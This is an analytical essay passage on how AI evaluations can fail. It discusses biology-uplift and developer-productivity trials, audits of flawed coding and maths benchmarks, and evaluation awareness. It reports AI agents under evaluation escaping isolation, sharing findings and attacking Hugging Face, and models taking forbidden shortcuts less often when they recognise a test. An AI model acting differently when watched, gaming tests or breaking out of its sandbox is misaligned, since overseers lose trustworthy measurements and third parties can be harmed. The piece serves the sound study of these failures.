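Evaluators can avoid the question of resemblance by observing the outcome they care about, or something close to it. For the biology test, they can measure whether novices do better in a laboratory when they can use a language model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

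For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) together modeled the core steps of producing a virus from its genetic code. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

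| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants with good attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. On the main outcome, the group with language models did slightly worse, but there were too few successes for the gap to mean much. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped a little or a lot, or made success somewhat less likely.

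The organisers had chosen these models for their scores on written tests, including ProtocolQA. They report that leading models were outperforming experts on tests of protocol design, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. Someone who took the scores at face value might have expected novices with access to the models to do far better than those without.

Specialists and practised forecasters did expect that. They predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. In the group with models, 27% would have been about 21 people, but only four completed it. The organisers had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group succeeded at it.

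The trial is good evidence that a model beating experts on paper does not mean novices using it will finish far more often. It is much weaker evidence that the models were no help, because with so few successes it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

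The trial also doesn't show that written tests are useless, because it compared people with and without access to models, not high-scoring models with low-scoring ones. The results do suggest why a model with a high score might not help beginners much. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

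The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and people have had more practice with such tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background. That judgement was about a much newer model and somewhat different users, so the trial neither confirms nor refutes it.

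### Developers with and without AI

A trial can also show that nearly everyone was wrong about the direction of an effect. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task.

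The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6, so they were not generally bad at judging their work. They had also recorded those times themselves, so their own records contradicted their impression. The three groups of forecasters had different backgrounds, which usually makes agreement more convincing. But much of the earlier research that might have guided them had found that AI speeds up programming, and that research often used artificial tasks or measures such as lines of code, which AI can increase without saving time.

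The researchers' choices affected the size of the result. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%. This falls to 19% after adjusting for task difficulty, because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the programmers made beforehand. Other reasonable methods of analysis also gave a slowdown.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, and METR (2026) published its results alongside those of the first.

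| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 programmers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it calls its new data very weak evidence of how much faster. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and the work for which AI saved the most time.

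The first trial already had some selection in which tasks developers submitted. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. METR gave specific reasons for thinking that this problem had since become worse, and proposed designs that would reduce it, such as giving programmers fixed tasks. A sceptic may suspect METR of explaining away a small effect because it expected a larger one, but METR also published the unadjusted figures, which readers can use even if they reject its explanation.

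Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial. In a post about its survey of AI use, METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The same problem arose when METR studied how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. The company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to its own index of benchmark scores.

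These figures measure different things, since a company may not speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR treated the staff's estimates as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

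### The Hugging Face incident

An outcome can also refute an assumption that nobody set out to test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their ability to attack computer systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluators had assumed that the agents were isolated, but METR found in an August 2026 report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

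Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The public therefore first learned of the evidence against the assumption from the victim, which had not helped design the evaluation and had no reason to protect the evaluation's reputation.

Isolation also matters for interpreting the scores. If agents share what they discover, one agent's success partly reflects the work of others, so evaluators can't treat 1,200 attempts as 1,200 independent measurements. They might agree on how to score every attempt without noticing this problem.

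Investigators had to interpret records to establish what had happened, and other people had to trust them. But the agents got out despite the evaluators' earlier confidence in the isolation.

### Whether design decisions bring consensus back in

People made decisions in each of these cases, so a defender of P3 can object that acceptance has only moved from the verdict to the design of the check.

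| Case | What people decided | What they could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Blind injection | Which signal to plant, how to count accidental matches, and how rare they must be | Whether the search would pick out the signal |
| AuditBench | Which behaviours to plant, how many guesses to allow, and what counts as a correct guess | Which tools would help the investigator |
| Novice trial | Who counts as a novice, which tasks to set, how long to allow, and what counts as success | Whether the cells lived and the DNA had the right sequence |
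| Developer trial | Whom to recruit, how to measure time, and how to adjust for difficulty | How long the work took with and without AI |
| Hugging Face | Which safeguards to use, and what to count as isolation | Whether the agents got out |

The objection is right that a different decision can lead to a different headline. Hong and colleagues could have made cell culture the main outcome and reported that 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but that would have answered a different question. Once they had asked how many people would complete the core sequence, nobody's expectations could raise the number from four to 21.

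Decisions are more likely to bias a trial when people make them after seeing the results. Suppose a trial measures 20 independent outcomes and a model affects none of them. If evaluators count any outcome with a P value below 0.05 as a success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Evaluators who could choose their main outcome afterwards could therefore often get the result they wanted, and the trial would no longer be an outside check.

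This is why it matters that Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the participants began work, and fixed their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group. The P value of 0.025 for cell culture is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is one of several comparisons and leaves out people with poor attendance. The estimate of 1.4 also calls for caution, because the researchers planned that analysis afterwards. Early in the trial, they began letting people move on from the pipetting task with a less accurate result because so few had passed, but this change applied to both groups, so it did not favour either.

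A sceptic can also question the decision to treat the outcome as relevant. The organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Someone planning real harm would face other obstacles, and might have more time and skill. Inferring the real danger from the trial is therefore a further step, much like inferring laboratory performance from a written test. Evaluators have to judge how good that inference is, and they may agree with each other and still be wrong.

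But the trial requires a shorter inference, because the participants were people doing laboratory work rather than a model answering questions about it. Critics can also test the remaining assumptions. Someone who thinks eight weeks was too short can run a longer trial, and someone who thinks undergraduates are the wrong population can recruit other people. In each case the critic chooses the new design, but the result still depends on how the participants perform.

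Finally, people decide how to respond to an unwelcome result. Evaluators who still believe in the biology test could blame the novices, the models' age or the small number of successes, and some of these explanations may be correct. Writing down in advance what would change their minds would make it harder to excuse every failure. For example, they could announce that they will stop treating the score as a sign of uplift if novices with a model that scores 80% do no better than novices with one that scores 40%, in a trial large enough to detect a difference worth worrying about. They would still have to agree on what difference is worth worrying about, but if the two groups then did equally well, evaluators who kept using the score that way would be breaking their own rule.

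## Errors shared by a whole evaluating community

A community-wide error is a mistake in a standard or verdict that a community relies on and that its usual checks have missed. A few members may have doubts, but the rest treat the standard as sound. On the constitution reading, evaluators' agreement is what makes a verdict correct, so such errors are impossible. On the evidence reading, agreement is the only evidence anyone has that a verdict is correct, so nobody could discover them. AI evaluators have recently discovered several such errors, which is a problem for both readings.

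### Three benchmarks that experts had checked or recommended

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each problem is a bug that someone reported in an open-source program and that programmers later fixed. The model gets the report and the unfixed code, and writes its own fix. Evaluators then check that fix by running tests that came with the original one and that the model has not seen.

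Some of those tests rejected good repairs, so OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench produced a cleaner version. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers screened 1,699 problems. Three of them labelled each problem, and the team discarded it if even one found a serious flaw. This removed 68.3% of the problems, and the team kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2% on the new version, and SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

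OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). Those 82 make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, but the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

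One flawed problem involves changing a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of certain labels in the code. The tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the problem never mentions, so a repair that uses any other name crashes before the tests can check whether it works. Another problem describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check the repair of two other faults. About 35.5% of the audited problems had tests that required a particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for features that the problem did not mention.

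OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running tests and inspecting failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

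FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised a full human review before it released new scores. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the revised version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

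If the 2024 sample was typical, the second reviewers missed about seven in eight faulty problems. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark grew in the meantime and Epoch may have counted smaller errors in 2026. But it is a real example of two groups of experts agreeing on about 95% of items while both missing most of the errors.

The programmers who screened SWE-bench in 2024 had to imagine good repairs that a test might reject, but by 2026 the auditors had actual repairs that the tests had rejected. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a similar case. The chemist Sebastian Pios had an AI model that kept predicting boiling points that differed from those in a reference database more than 75 years old. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original papers, he found that the errors were in the database. Some modern reference works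 had also copied inaccurate measurements from century-old studies, so their agreement was no evidence that the figures were right.

### How such scores enter safety decisions

SWE-bench and FrontierMath measure capability, not safety, but developers use capability scores to judge how dangerous a model might be. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as one of several tests for whether a model had reached "Medium" risk of acting autonomously. In July 2026, Anthropic noted in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as posing very low alignment risk.

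A flawed test can hide a dangerous capability. If nobody can honestly pass the 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified, a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards at 85% would never have to introduce them, however capable its models became. When OpenAI reported its audit, the best published score was 80.9%, so progress could have seemed to be slowing because models were running out of solvable problems.

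Errors that make a threshold unreliable may still leave comparisons between models accurate. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed similar (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A verdict like Anthropic's, which compares a new model with an older one, is therefore less exposed to this type of error, though it still depends on the older model's rating being right.

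How auditors choose what to check also affects which errors they find. OpenAI audited the problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, so it mostly found faults that made models look worse than they were. A test can also be too weak and pass an incomplete repair, but that fault would appear among the successes. In SWE-bench Pro, where the filter did not look only at failures, the engineers found that such weak tests were the most common issue in 9.4% of tasks. A safety team would make the same mistake if it rechecked only the results that made its model look dangerous. Even if it corrected only real faults, the model would end up looking safer than it is.

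### The argument from correction

Evaluators' acceptance of a standard probably does not make it right. In 2025, the accepted tests for the diagram problem rejected code that solved it without using the name "get_annotation". If acceptance made the standard right, that code would have been wrong in 2025 and become right in February 2026 without any change to it. It is much more plausible that the code was right all along and that evaluators had been scoring it wrongly.

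A defender of consensus can reply that a correction is only a later consensus. The engineers agreed that the test was unfair, another team agreed with them, and OpenAI published the result. When evaluators now say that the code was right all along, they are judging the past by their current standard. On this view, a whole community can be wrong, but only in the sense that a later community rejects what it accepted.

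This reply is consistent, and the history of SWE-bench Pro gives it some support. Developers who followed OpenAI's February 2026 advice would have thought they were replacing a bad standard with a better one, but OpenAI later withdrew it. A correction therefore doesn't guarantee that the new standard is right.

But the reply leaves out why the evaluators changed their minds. The tests called a function that the problem never mentioned, which made good code crash. The code would have crashed in 2024 as well, and would have kept crashing even if nobody had ever looked into it. The fault can explain the later rejection only if it is something more than that rejection. Mark Johnston's objection about the red apple works in the same way.

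The evaluators did not need a new standard to call the test faulty. They had held since 2024 that the benchmark was meant to find out whether a model can fix the problem described, and the test failed by that standard. The defender may accept that the crash explains the change of mind and still insist that people had to decide to call it a fault. But deciding instead that guessing the right name was part of the task would have conflicted with the purpose the evaluators had already stated.

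This reply works less well when the fault is a matter of degree. OpenAI's agents and engineers reviewed the same flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and the agents classed 200 as broken while the engineers classed 249. Part of the difference may come from how much each group expected a programmer to infer from the surrounding code, which depends on the habits of the profession. There may be no exact number of broken tasks that both groups could have gotten wrong.

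Sometimes a community changes a standard without correcting a mistake. In 2019 metrologists replaced the metal cylinder in Paris that had defined the kilogram, but nobody had been wrong to say that it weighed one kilogram. If raters ten years from now call a joke offensive that today's raters call harmless, they may have noticed something today's raters missed, or people may have come to mind such jokes more. The argument from correction applies to a change of labels only if someone can identify what the earlier raters missed.

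A more cautious defender could say that a standard is right if evaluators would accept it after investigating everything relevant. On this view, SWE-bench Verified was faulty in 2024 because further investigation would have led people to reject its tests. This avoids the argument but gives up the conclusion that evaluations have no grounding beyond acceptance. A standard that evaluators accept today could be wrong, depending on what investigations they have not yet carried out would show.

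The three corrections also count against P3, the premise that passing a check shows only acceptance. OpenAI had helped build one of the benchmarks and recommended another, and its audits found errors in both. But these benchmarks were relatively easy to check, since a computer can run code and a mathematician can work through a proof. If a set of harmful requests contained as many mistakes as FrontierMath did, evaluators would find them much harder to detect. The corrections show that evaluators can discover some errors they all share, but not how many remain.

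### When people aim at the score

A test can also become faulty after evaluators adopt it, because people start working to improve the scores. The best-known statement of this problem is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. In its popular form, it says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *EvalSafetyGap* lists four types of failure distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the biology test they might look like this:

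- Regressional: scores partly reflect luck, so the highest scorer is usually luckier than average as well as better. If half the variation in scores is due to chance, a model that scores 10 points above average will typically be only about 5 points above average in ability.
- Extremal: scores and laboratory usefulness may rise together among weak models but come apart among models that all score above 90%.
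- Causal: a developer raises the score by something that does not affect usefulness, such as practice at multiple-choice questions.
- Adversarial: someone who knows how the test works exploits it, for instance by training a model to do badly on questions that look like biology exams.

*EvalSafetyGap* warns that a suspicious score is not enough to tell which of these has happened. Evaluators need evidence of the mechanism.

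Scores can also rise unintentionally. The problems and solutions in SWE-bench Verified are public, and developers often train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about what they remembered. For some tasks, each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word, and one did so given only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, its written reasoning included the software version that introduced a required but unstated feature.

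Unfair tests could therefore lower a score while remembered answers raised it. The two errors vary from model to model, so they do not cancel. All developers could have agreed on how to calculate the score and on its value without knowing how much of it reflected skill.

### When the concept changes to fit the test

Goodhart's law assumes that the thing people want to measure stays the same while the measure drifts away from it. The philosopher Ian Hacking described cases where the thing itself changes. When doctors or officials classify people, those people may learn about the classification and behave differently, and the experts then have to revise their description. Hacking called this a looping effect. It doesn't occur with objects such as quarks, which don't respond to how physicists classify them.

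Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that AI benchmarks create a self-reinforcing loop. Researchers first assume that a good benchmark score indicates some broader capability, then design systems to score well. Over time they come to understand the capability as whatever such systems do, and they stop looking for the parts that the benchmark cannot measure. Kalaitzidis calls this an evaluation trap because researchers caught in it see steady progress. If systems fail outside the benchmark, researchers respond with more data and training, which improves the scores again.

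Kalaitzidis's main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously, by interacting with the world without engineers organising their training. They suggest comparing how many attempts a machine and a person need to learn a new task, and measuring how many hours of speech the machine must hear to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that a machine could do well on both measures through extensive earlier training, without learning autonomously. He proposes interrupting the feedback that a machine gets from its surroundings. If it really learns from that feedback, its learning should suffer.

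He would ask of any benchmark whether a system without the capability could pass it, and whether the benchmark can identify a system that has it. He says his approach would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new situations just as well as those designed by his method.

The example shows a mismatch between a claim and the tests proposed for it. It is much weaker evidence of a trap, because a trap develops over years and Kalaitzidis examines a single recent paper. To show that a benchmark had changed what researchers mean by "learning" or "reasoning", he would need to trace how they used the word before and after adopting the benchmark. He also defines capabilities by their inner mechanism, which suits claims about learning but not uplift. If a model helps a novice grow a pathogen by reciting a memorised manual, the help is just as dangerous as if the model had understood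 the biology. A better question for the biology test is whether a model that gives novices no useful help could still pass.

### Telling a trap from a refinement

Scientists often change a concept because of what they measure, and they are often right to. Metal feels colder than wood in the same room, but physicists concluded that both have the same temperature and that touch is misleading. A critic at the time might have complained that they were redefining cold to fit their thermometers.

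One sign that this was a refinement is that the new concept was useful for more than predicting thermometer readings. People could also use it to predict when substances would melt and how engines would perform, and to explain why touch misleads, since metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does. In a trap, the redefined concept predicts little beyond scores on similar tests.

The reason for the change matters too. If laboratory trials showed that models help novices keep cells alive but not assemble DNA, evaluators might replace "helps a novice" with two narrower abilities and test for them separately. They would be changing the concept because of what they had learned about novices. If they instead dropped laboratory work from the definition because a written exam can't measure it, they would be changing the concept so that they could keep using the exam.

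Evaluators who redefine "helping a novice" can also keep asking the original question, whether novices with a high-scoring model do better at lab work, and try to answer it by other means. If the novices do better, evaluators have lost little by changing the definition, but if they don't, evaluators have stopped measuring what the developer wanted to know. A community is more likely to be stuck in a shared error if nobody has asked the original question for years or if people have begun to call it meaningless.

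None of these signs is conclusive early on. A new concept may take years to prove useful, and until then a refinement can look the same as a shared error. A sceptic can fairly say that evaluators who have just redefined a capability cannot yet claim to understand it better.

### Models that recognise a test

Hacking's loop involved people who knew how others were classifying them. Similarly, language models can detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The clues may include an overly dramatic scenario, data that look invented, or inconsistent replies from a tool.

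Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A month later, Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The company explained that the model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025).

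More recent figures from Anthropic are higher, but they measure something different. Its investigators use tools that reveal some of what happens inside a model, and a judge then scores each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model seems to have treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the company's verdict. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports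 that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

A small experiment gives an idea of how large the effect could be. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how a researcher gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figure fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days, and a model that is told about a test may not behave like one that works it out.

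Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real use of OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

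The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Those that correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings respected them in 61.3% of attempts. Those that guessed it was about ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material respected the warnings in only 22.8%. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately. Still, their result means that evaluators cannot assume a model always behaves better when it notices a test.

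Evaluation awareness can mislead every evaluator at once because the source of the error is the model, which they all share. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 34% of cases when it thinks the work is real and in 7% when it thinks it is being tested, as in the Fable experiment. Suppose also that it recognises 90% of tests, and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. The shortcut rates are then:

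- in tests: 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%
- in real use: 0.05 × 7% + 0.95 × 34% ≈ 32.7%

Ten independent teams with equally recognisable tests would all report a rate of about 10%. They could label every transcript correctly and agree almost perfectly, even though the true rate would be more than three times as high. More tests of the same kind would only make them more confident. The teams would be like the raters who shared an incomplete guideline, except that nobody would have mislabelled anything.

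Evaluators would have a better chance of noticing a shared error if their results disagreed. If one team built a test that the model recognised only 30% of the time, that team would find a shortcut rate of about 26%, and the others would have to explain the difference. Evaluators can create such differences on purpose by running the same test with and without signs that it is a test, or by comparing it with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. They may have to keep doing so, because OpenAI warns that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.
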